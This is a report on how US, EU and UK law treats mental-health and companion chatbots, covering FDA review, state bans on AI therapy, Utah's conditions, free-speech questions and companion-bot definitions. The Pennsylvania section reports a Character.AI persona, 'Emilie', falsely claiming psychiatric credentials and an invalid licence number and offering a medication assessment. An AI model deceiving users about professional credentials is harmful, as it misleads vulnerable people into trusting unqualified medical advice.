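On 6 November 2025 the FDA presented a hypothetical product to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts. In the scenario, a doctor has diagnosed a patient with major depressive disorder. The patient refuses therapy with a person but is willing to try software, so the doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a large language model. The chatbot is intended for adults aged 22 and over who have no therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

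The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee saw a benefit in earlier and wider access, especially in rural areas. The committee wanted the doctor to examine the patient thoroughly first, because substance use or a metabolic disorder can cause psychiatric symptoms. Doctor and patient should agree on a plan in case the symptoms worsen, and a single tap in the app could connect the patient with more help. The label should give the intended use, the limits, crisis information and warnings against overuse.

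Members doubted that patients on a waiting list would make a good comparison group. They wanted trials to measure how well patients function in daily life as well as their scores on a depression questionnaire, and to count the dangerous moments that the chatbot missed. After launch, the manufacturer should watch for declining performance and for "scope creep", the gradual use of the product for purposes it was never tested for.

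The FDA then loosened the conditions in stages. The minutes record that the committee considered all three over-the-counter versions significantly riskier than the prescription product:

| Version of the product | The committee's view |
|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis | Conceivable only for mild depression, with reliable proof of the diagnosis and evidence equal to that for supervised use |
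| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression itself | Substantially riskier, because it must rule out other illnesses and detect suicidality, which current systems cannot do reliably |
| The same, for several conditions involving sadness | The riskiest, with a very high bar for evidence |

For patients aged 21 and under, members supported prescribed use only with large paediatric trials, age-appropriate design and continuous oversight by clinicians. They expressed "strong discomfort" with over-the-counter or autonomous versions. However, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the GAO, the congressional audit office.

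Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth team tested the therapy chatbot Therabot in a randomised trial, warned the committee against rules that tie a product to one diagnosis or to a prescription. Patients often have several conditions, and strict rules for purpose-built products leave people with general-purpose models that nobody has reviewed. This is a serious objection to the committee's caution, but it supports a workable route to authorisation more than a low standard of proof. The chair had excluded broadly available chatbots from the meeting, so the experts spent the day on a hypothetical product, and the chatbots people were already using came up mainly in the speakers' complaints.

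### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA returned to generative AI on 18 August 2026 with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers all medical devices that use the technology. The paper contains 26 questions for the public and no rules. On the paper's web page, the FDA cautions that the document is not guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for what the paper discusses.

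The proposed framework rates a device's risk on two axes. The first is what the software does, and *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: offering information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously. The second is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. A chatbot that explains what CBT is would rank low on both axes. One that treats depression without a clinician would rank high on both, since a wrong reply to a suicidal user can be fatal.

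The FDA is considering a *competency-based* approach to review before sale, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Standardised tests would first measure the device's knowledge and safety. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, for instance by running the device on real cases without its answers reaching the patient, or by using actors as patients. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA does not suggest a prospective trial for every device. Unless the FDA required one for a depression chatbot, this approach would demand less than the advisers did when they called for high-quality trials over a substantial time.

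The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* welcomes this as the most important idea in the FDA's paper. Lenz is less hopeful, noting that the agency has mentioned this trade before and been reluctant to make it. The trade is easier to defend for software that drafts radiology reports for a doctor to check than for software that talks to depressed people without a clinician present, because monitoring may detect a problem only after someone has been harmed.

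Many manufacturers will build on another company's *foundation model*, a general model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. The FDA would hold the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. The model's developer could help by voluntarily submitting confidential information in a master file for the FDA to consult. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency wants advice on how manufacturers should detect changes in a model they do not control.

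The framework's axes measure the risk of a device but don't help a provider decide whether its chatbot is one. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as the framework's first gap. The companies selling companions and stress coaches maintain that their products are not devices.

The public sent more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA not to apply them to software that does not meet the statutory definition of a device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. States,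 not the FDA, license doctors, which raises the question of who should set an examination modelled on medical training.

The FDA has still not authorised a generative AI device for mental health. A federal health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had not authorised a generative AI device of any kind. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a status page from the maker of a wellness app, found no generative AI devices for mental health among the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices at the end of that month. In July the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but the app is not conversational. Limbic's telephone therapy runs under the pilot scheme's exemption. The FDA has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction".

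### Intended purpose in the EU and the UK

European law uses a similar test but gives more weight to the manufacturer's own words. Under the EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, treating or alleviating disease. The *intended purpose* is the use stated in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Unlike the American regulation, this definition does not mention design or the circumstances of sale. The preamble excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being from the regulation.

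In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the earlier directive, that the maker of a system for recording brain activity did not have to certify it as a medical device, because the maker did not intend it for medical use. The provider of a companion app could make the same argument if its advertising carefully avoids medical claims. A provider that advertises treatment in one place and disclaims it in another has a much weaker case, since its advertisements are part of the evidence of what it intends the app to do.

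Once a chatbot qualifies as a medical device, European classification can be stricter than American. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, which requires certification by an independent organisation called a *notified body*. The EU's official guidance on medical software assigns class III, the highest, to software that diagnoses a patient and adapts its treatment of depression to the result. The EU's AI Act adds its own obligations.

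Great Britain has kept rules derived from older European law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental health technology in 2025. Under this guidance, whether a product qualifies as a medical device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how much the software does, so an electronic self-help leaflet is less likely to qualify than a program that tailors therapy to each user. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to specify what their software does, which patients it is for, and who will use it. In its guidance on borderline products, the agency rejects a general notice such as "this is not a medical device" when the labelling or promotion makes or implies medical claims.

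### Can a disclaimer keep a chatbot out?

Critics object that a provider can avoid device regulation by calling its chatbot a companion and adding a notice that it does not provide treatment, even if the chatbot counsels people with depression. Wright told the FDA's advisers about a grey area of products that people use as mental health tools but companies market as something else. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI health tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as devices.

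Legally, a notice is only one piece of evidence about intended use. In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes a fitness band, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. Whoop maintained that the feature was for wellness. The agency replied that a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high blood pressure, so the company's label did not settle the matter. A chatbot's design can likewise show its intended use. A depression questionnaire at sign-up, sessions that follow a treatment manual, and instructions telling the model to reduce symptoms all point to therapy, whatever the terms of service say.

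This answer is correct but only partly reassuring. A kind question about someone's day has no obvious medical meaning, unlike a blood pressure reading. Much of the revealing evidence about a chatbot is in system instructions that outsiders cannot see, and Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed FDA could keep up with such products even after authorising them. Policy can also change. Six months after the letter to Whoop, the new wellness guidance accepted a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure, if the maker has validated the readings.

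Slingshot defends Ash on the grounds that it repeatedly tells users, before and during use, that the app cannot diagnose and that they should combine it with professional care. Such disclosures are better evidence of a company's intent than a line buried in the terms, but they do not change what the chatbot does in conversation. Thomas Maddox, a member of the committee, argued that reminders cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, and that regulators may need to limit what these systems are allowed to do.

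Regulating by actual use would close the gap but have serious drawbacks. If a general assistant became a device because a tenth of its users turned to it for comfort, its provider would need authorisation for a product that also writes emails, and would probably respond by stopping it from discussing feelings at all. It seems more practical to keep the intended-use test and apply it to the whole inventory, including what the provider knows about its users and what it does with that knowledge.

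### The four descriptions

The results below are the most likely readings of the rules for the example chatbot, because neither the FDA nor a court has ruled on products quite like it.

| Version | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Not a device | Not a device |
| Companion | Not a device | Not a device |
| Stress coach | Not a device, under the healthy-lifestyle exclusion | Not a device, as well-being software |
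| Therapist | Device, probably through De Novo | Device, at least class IIa in the EU |

Like a magnifying glass sold for general use, a general assistant is not a medical device. Adding a feature with a medical purpose, such as a "depression check", could change that, because the FDA can assess one function of a product separately from the rest.

The provider describes the companion as offering friendship and relief from loneliness. Loneliness is neither a disease nor one of the wellness subjects in the FDA's guidance, so the provider's best argument is that the product does not meet the definition of a device. The provider would lose that argument if it advertised an AI friend to people with social anxiety as a way to ease their symptoms.

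The stress coach has the clearest wording of the four, since everyday stress, better sleep and healthy habits are all standard wellness subjects. The provider could probably add that relaxation, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety, but it would then be relying on the FDA's policy. The risk lies in the conversations, because the design contradicts the store listing if the system instructions direct the model to detect depressed users and take them through CBT.

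The provider of the therapist version names a disease and promises to relieve its symptoms, which is a device claim in all three jurisdictions. The notice that it is "for information and entertainment only" does not change this. The version also differs from the low-risk tools that the FDA leaves alone, because it offers a full treatment. The provider sells it without a prescription and asks users whether a doctor has diagnosed them with depression, but does not check the answer. In practice it would treat people with no diagnosis, with less assurance of who they are than the advisory committee demanded for even the mildest over-the-counter case. The provider cannot lawfully sell this version in the United States without authorisation or a place in a scheme such as the FDA's pilot.

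## Keeping within the rules for licensed professions

Even with the FDA's authorisation, a provider could not necessarily offer a therapy chatbot throughout the United States, because the states decide who may practise psychotherapy, medicine or law. Their licensing laws used to concern people, but since 2025 several states have also passed laws about chatbots. Some restrict what a provider may claim about its chatbot, others forbid offering the service at all, and Utah's allows the service under certain conditions. A provider that removes the word "therapist" from its advertising may comply with a law about claims but still break a law about services.

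### Laws on what a provider may claim

Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, has one operative sentence, which bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising or representing to the public that the system "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). The law does not regulate the conversation itself, so a chatbot could take a Tennessean through a full course of CBT as long as nobody presented it as a psychologist or counsellor. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and individuals can also sue (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*).

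As introduced, the Tennessee bill would have banned developing or deploying a system that makes such a claim, according to the state's Department of Health. The final version instead forbids the developer or deployer to make the claim. If a chatbot spontaneously tells a user that it is a licensed counsellor, its provider can argue that the company itself made no such claim.

California's AB 489 closes that gap. A company may not have its AI system use restricted "terms, letters or phrases" to represent or imply that it is a licensed health care provider, and the relevant licensing board can act on violations (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Idaho passed a law on such claims in the same week as Tennessee, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports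 that Nebraska followed on 14 April 2026 with a law that bars conversational AI services from presenting themselves as designed to provide professional mental health care.

### Laws on who may provide therapy

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, no company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as any service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" could cover every meditation app, but the Act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. It also exempts religious counselling and peer support, but peer support must come from people with "lived experience" of mental illness or addiction,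 which a chatbot does not have.

The Illinois ban still applies when a company hires a licensed professional to supervise its chatbot. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with them. They must also approve any treatment plan it drafts. As worded, the law would make Limbic's supervised telephone therapy, which runs under an FDA pilot, unlawful in the state unless a court found that federal law overrides it.

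The Act's definition of *therapeutic communication* includes offering empathy to a distressed person, but only in "a clinical or professional setting", and the rule that uses the definition applies to licensed professionals. The definition therefore does not make a companion chatbot's sympathy a form of therapy.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restricts both claims and services. A provider may not call its system, or any avatar within it, a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, or "knowingly" cause or program the system to make that claim. A persona written by the provider clearly falls under this rule. One written by a user is a harder case, at least until the provider learns of it from a complaint or a newspaper's test. The service ban covers any system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it.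 A general assistant that gives the same advice probably falls outside the ban, however people use it.

Three more states adopted service bans in 2026, and they differ mainly in the exceptions they allow:

| State | Service that a company may not offer through AI | Main exceptions for treatment by chatbot | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Diagnosing, treating or improving mental health | None | Up to $10,000 per violation |
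| Nevada | What would be professional care if a person provided it | None | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Maine | Therapy or psychotherapy | Research | Unfair trade practices law |
| Vermont | Diagnosing, treating or addressing mental health problems | Approved research; FDA-authorised products that a professional prescribes or recommends | Consumer protection law, including private suits |
| Rhode Island | Diagnosing or treating mental health problems | Approved research; systems that the FDA has reviewed and cleared | Investigation by the state, but no general fine |

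The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) is modeled largely on the Illinois law but omits the word "improve". A stress coach therefore faces less legal risk in Rhode Island than in Illinois.

The Vermont General Assembly's *No. 156* (2026) covers services that work through therapeutic communications "and therapeutic decisions", and defines a therapeutic decision as the final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. A provider could argue that the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that comforts people but never decides on their treatment. Vermont also counts peer supporters, and unlicensed psychotherapists on the state's roster, as mental health professionals. Its legislators evidently cared more about having a human provide the service than about whether that human held a licence.

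### Utah's conditions

Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), a *mental health chatbot* uses generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. The supplier must also represent, or a reasonable person would have to believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone "manage or treat mental health conditions". Because a reasonable person's belief is enough, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not by itself exempt a product. The law does not cover chatbots that offer only scripted exercises or that only match people with human therapists.

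A mental health chatbot must state clearly that it is AI and not a human:

- before the user gets access to its features;
- at the start of a conversation, if the user has been away for more than seven days;
- whenever the user asks.

The supplier must label any advertisement in the conversation and disclose who is paying for it. It may not use what people type to choose or tailor advertisements, except advertisements for the chatbot itself. The chapter also bans selling users' data. Each violation can cost $2,500, and violating an order can cost another $5,000. A court can also make the supplier hand over the money it earned unlawfully.

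The Utah Legislature's *Mental health chatbots*, a separate section of the code, gives suppliers an *affirmative defence*, a set of facts that defeats a claim if the defendant proves them. To use it, a supplier must write a policy on safety and purpose, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the chatbot responds in real time to acute danger, and how the supplier puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. The supplier must also document its foundation model and training data. The hardest requirement is to test the chatbot, before launch and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. The statute does not define how to measure either risk.

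This defence applies only to two subsections of Utah's professional licensing law, on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, so it is narrower than summaries of the law suggest. A supplier whose policy meets every requirement can still be fined for failing to tell users that they are talking to AI. The section also states that it does not recognise any chatbot as a licensed therapist.

### Why published counts differ

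*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Two weeks earlier, Moen had counted six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah, but only four that ban offering it. Moen left out Maine and Colorado because he or she included only laws that could be read in an official text. A MultiState map from April shows five states, including Idaho, because most of the 2026 laws had not yet passed.

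Going by the statutes' text, five states ban the service itself, namely Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Vermont and Rhode Island. Ruder's list includes Tennessee, which restricts only claims, and Colorado, whose bill changed before it became law. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1195* (2026) would have made it unlawful for a company to offer psychotherapy unless a regulated professional provided it. The act that the governor approved in June, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026), omits that clause. In Digital Health Insights (2026), the sponsor, Gretchen Rydin, still describes the law as prohibiting "the use of AI to independently provide therapy to a patient".

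Under the enacted law, therapists may let an AI system hold therapeutic conversations with clients only if the therapist takes part in real time. A company's "advertising, interface, or outputs" may not imply that the system provides psychotherapy, that its answers are equivalent to a licensed therapist's, or that users' data has the same confidentiality as in therapy. Self-help, coaching and other wellness tools are exempt if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and if they conspicuously disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. A similar exemption for FDA-authorised products also excludes those that diagnose or treat disorders, so it is of little use to a product authorised to treat depression.

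Sources give different start dates for Rhode Island's AI therapy ban. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives 1 January 2027. According to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island Joins States Regulating AI in Healthcare* (2026), the ban took effect on 22 June 2026, and the January date is for the state's separate law on companion chatbots.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

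A state can also use its existing licensing laws. On 1 May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State asked the Commonwealth Court to stop Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, from practising medicine without a licence. White reports that the suit resulted from the work of a task force that had been looking since February for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

The complaint rests on a conversation with Emilie, the "doctor of psychiatry" persona. A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. The investigator asked whether the assessment could show if medication would help, and the chatbot replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London,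 seven years in practice and registration in the United Kingdom. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a licence there too, along with "a stint in Philadelphia", and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful to practise medicine, or "attempt to offer to practice" it, without a licence. The department argues that the company did this by allowing a character, Emilie, to talk with the public while presenting herself as a licensed doctor. On this theory, the company is responsible for what the character says, whoever wrote its description. The Act also lets a court issue an injunction without proof that anyone was injured, so the department doesn't need to find a patient who believed Emilie. The department has asked for an order to stop the conduct, not for damages.

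Character.AI's obvious defence is that it labels its characters as fiction, and an actor who plays a doctor is not practising medicine. The company can add that the investigator was also role-playing, since he had set up his own character to talk to Emilie. But an actor does not offer to assess audience members for medication, as Emilie did with the investigator. The department's case is strongest on the false licence number, whose only purpose is to make the claim to be licensed believable. It is weaker on the word "practise", because nobody is treated when an assessment is booked but never takes place. If the court accepts the department's theory, other states could bring similar cases without new laws; otherwise, laws such as California's AB 489 become more important.

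### Legal and financial advice

The general assistant in the example is described as giving "answers to any question", which includes questions for a lawyer. Every state restricts the practice of law, and courts commonly distinguish general legal information, which anyone may publish, from advice that applies the law to one person's circumstances. Chatbot users naturally describe their circumstances, which blurs this distinction. For example, a user who asks "What is a security deposit?" wants information, but one who adds "My landlord has kept mine, what should I do?" is seeking advice.

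Courts faced the problem with much simpler software. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a bankruptcy website had practised law without a licence. The site asked customers questions and chose which of their property to claim as exempt from creditors. It also advertised that its system knew the law. In 1999, a federal court in Texas ruled that a program for writing wills and contracts amounted to unlicensed practice. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Colorado's exemption for wellness tools works in much the same way.

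A company that calls its chatbot a lawyer also risks violating advertising law, as the Federal Trade Commission's order against DoNotPay showed. Dropping the title does not solve the licensing problem, because the courts in both cases looked at what the software did for its customers.

The federal Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone whose business is giving paid advice about securities, such as shares and bonds. Advisers generally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state, and they owe their clients a fiduciary duty. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court excluded publishers whose newsletters give every reader the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that asks about a user's savings, age and plans before recommending a fund is much more like an adviser than a newsletter. Automated investment services already register because they tailor their advice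 in this way. Help with bills or a household budget is outside the Act because it does not concern securities.

It is less clear whether a general assistant that occasionally answers subscribers' questions about securities is in the business of advising on them. Renaming it "your AI investment adviser" would largely settle that it is.

### Free speech after *Chiles v. Salazar*

Talk therapy consists of words, so a law against providing it by chatbot may restrict speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. The Supreme Court considered this question for human therapists in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who worked only by talking, challenged a Colorado law against conversion therapy for minors, which attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. *The First Amendment in Therapy* recounts that two lower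 courts had upheld the law because they thought it regulated professional conduct and affected speech only incidentally.

The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, holding that the law, as applied to talk therapy, restricts speech based on viewpoint. Such a law faces *strict scrutiny*, so the state must prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains. Few laws pass this test. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that a state may not "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech" through limits on talk therapy.

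A state that defends a ban on AI therapy can therefore no longer count on the argument that therapy is treatment rather than speech. But the bans differ from Colorado's law. Illinois's ban, for example, applies whatever opinions the chatbot expresses, and Gorsuch called the question in *Chiles* "a narrow one" (Mauler and Osorio, 2026, *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*). Illinois could present its ban as an ordinary licensing rule about who may practise. A federal appeals court in New York took a similar view of legal advice in 2025. In *Upsolve v. James*, it applied a more lenient test to New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice, which a charity had challenged because it wanted to train volunteers to help people sued over debts.

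A provider would reply that Illinois has to examine a conversation's subject and purpose to tell whether the ban applies. That makes the law depend on content, and such laws usually face strict scrutiny too. The provider would also have to establish whose speech is at stake. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but its provider does, and users may have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of the company's chatbots is speech.

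Laws against false claims are much safer, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. Utah's duty to disclose a plain fact should also be fairly safe. After *Chiles*, the most vulnerable law would be one that restricted which views therapy chatbots may express on a subject. So a legislature might find it easier to defend a ban on the whole service than a rule against one harmful kind of advice. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that the decision could undermine states' authority over medical care generally, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). If she is right about the decision's reach, bans on the whole service are also vulnerable. No court has yet had to choose between these readings in a case about therapy by software.

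### Protection and access

Bob Morgan, who introduced the Illinois bill, argued that people in crisis had "unknowingly turned to AI for help" and that chatbots had pushed them towards dangerous and even lethal behaviour. Capitol Fax's *It’s a law* (2025) quotes Morgan describing the ban as a pause in AI's "unchecked expansion". The word "unknowingly" supports a narrower law than the one Illinois passed. If the problem is that people mistake a chatbot for a licensed therapist, rules on claims and disclosure deal with it. To justify banning the service, one must also show that chatbot therapy is too dangerous even for people who know what they are using. The FDA's advisers gave some support for this when they found that current systems cannot reliably detect suicidality.

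The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada could deny its residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. The loss would mainly affect people who don't have a therapist. More than 100 million Americans live in areas with a federally designated shortage of mental health professionals. Jacobson's warning that strict device rules leave people with unreviewed general-purpose models also applies to Nevada, because its ban on "specifically programmed" systems does not cover ChatGPT.

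That objection depends on the purpose-built product being better, and the FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device that would prove it. For now, the bans probably deprive people of less treatment than their critics suggest. That will change if a product passes review, because Illinois and Nevada make no exception for products that work. Rhode Island's law handles this better because it keeps untested therapy chatbots off the market but allows a cleared one without another vote of the legislature.

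### The example chatbot

One law of each kind is enough to show how the four descriptions differ:

| Version | Tennessee: claims | Illinois: service | Utah: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Complies | Probably outside the ban | Outside |
| Companion | Complies | Probably outside the ban | Probably outside |
| Stress coach | Complies | Uncertain, because of "improve" | Probably outside as described |
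| Therapist | Violates | Violates | Covered, and must meet the conditions |

The stress coach's provider should be careful with the claim "living well with anxiety", which the FDA's wellness policy allows. In Utah, the claim comes very close to offering help to "manage" a mental health condition, so the disclosure duties would probably apply. In Colorado, the coach can qualify for the wellness tool exemption only if its notice is conspicuous. The notice is now buried in the terms, so the provider should move it to the screen where people talk to the chatbot.

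Suppose the provider rewrites the therapist's description as "An AI program for depression. Proven CBT sessions, day or night." This probably complies with Tennessee law. It doesn't change the provider's legal position in Illinois, where the product still treats depression, or in Nevada, where the system instructions would show that the provider had specifically programmed it to do so. All four versions also let users write their own character, so any of them could become a "Dr. Emilie". The provider should block any reply in which the chatbot claims to hold a licence, whatever persona the user has chosen.

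The maximum penalties depend on what counts as one violation, which the statutes do not spell out. It could be the whole product, or each user who received it. If the million weekly users are spread like the American population, about 37,000 live in Illinois, 21,000 in Tennessee and 10,000 each in Nevada and Utah. For the therapist version, assuming that it also omits the disclosure in Utah, the two ways of counting give these maximums:

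| State | Maximum per violation | One violation in all | One violation per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | $5,000 | $5,000 | $105 million |
| Illinois | $10,000 | $10,000 | $370 million |
| Nevada | $15,000 | $15,000 | $150 million |
| Utah | $2,500 | $2,500 | $25 million |
| Total | | $32,500 | $650 million |

A large company could treat the lower total as a routine expense, but the higher one would ruin most start-ups. Illinois bases its penalties on the degree of harm and the circumstances, so the highest figure is unlikely for a first offence that hurt nobody. Nevada could count the claim and the service as separate violations, which would double its penalties. The general assistant and the companion would incur no penalties under these four laws as long as they did not claim to be therapists, even if some users talked to them about depression every night.

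## Meeting the American laws on companion chatbots

A provider that never calls its chatbot a therapist may avoid the bans in Illinois and Tennessee but still have to comply with state laws on companion chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The duties are broadly similar, but the definitions differ a good deal, so a provider first has to work out which laws cover its product.

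### Three definitions

New York's Article 47, in force since November 2025, looks at how the chatbot behaves. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), an "AI companion" is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by:

- remembering earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and keep it going;
- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct reply; and
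- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

Because the criteria are joined by "and", a chatbot that remembers a user's divorce and discusses it every evening is not covered by the law if it never asks about feelings unprompted. The article also exempts customer service bots, internal business tools and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. How a provider describes its chatbot can therefore help exempt the product.

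California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of how it is marketed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, the definition covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. The committee concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, since many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. A court need not follow that view, but it is a natural reading of "capable".

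The exemptions in SB 243 are narrow. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* (2026) lists chatbots used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship. It describes the covered products as ones "designed" to meet social or emotional needs. That description is narrower than the statute and might lead a provider to conclude wrongly that its general assistant is exempt.

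It is unclear whether SB 243 covers a company that offers only one chatbot. The law places its duties on whoever runs a "platform" that lets people engage with "companion chatbots", and the committee reads the plural to mean a platform with several chatbots. On that reading, a company with a single assistant might be exempt, but so would an app with a single virtual girlfriend, which the legislature can hardly have wanted.

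The broadest definition requires no relationship or emotion. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use it, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Chatbot laws*, and Tobey and colleagues add Connecticut. Colorado's version covers any publicly accessible AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*.

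The GUARD Act, a federal bill, uses another test, which is whether the developer designed or marketed the chatbot to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, classify this test as based on intent. It comes closest to the FDA's concept of intended use.

### The four descriptions under each definition

The example chatbot has the same memory in all four versions. Suppose it behaves according to the role in its instructions, so the friend, coach and therapist versions ask about feelings unprompted and the assistant version does not.

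| Version | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Probably outside | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Companion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Stress coach | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Therapist | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |

In New York, the general assistant does not ask the unprompted questions, and its advertised uses (emails, trips, bills) fit the exemption for efficiency tools reasonably well. In California, its memory and the option of giving it a character make it able to sustain a relationship, regardless of its store listing. In Colorado, its provider would have a weak argument that a tool for writing emails does not "primarily" simulate conversation, because people use the product by conversing with it.

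The stress coach opens with an unprompted question about an emotion, "How stressed have you felt this week?" New York's definition of human relationships is open-ended and mentions platonic interactions, so it could cover coaching even if the provider argues that coaching is a service and not a relationship. Renaming the companion a coach would therefore achieve little. Stopping the coach from asking about feelings would achieve more, at least in New York, but users would expect a stress coach to ask about them.

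### Lobbying over scope

Companies have put much of their effort into the definition of a companion chatbot, because it decides whether they have any duties at all. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but all except Georgia's exempted chatbots inside another service. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". Arizona's bill was vetoed.

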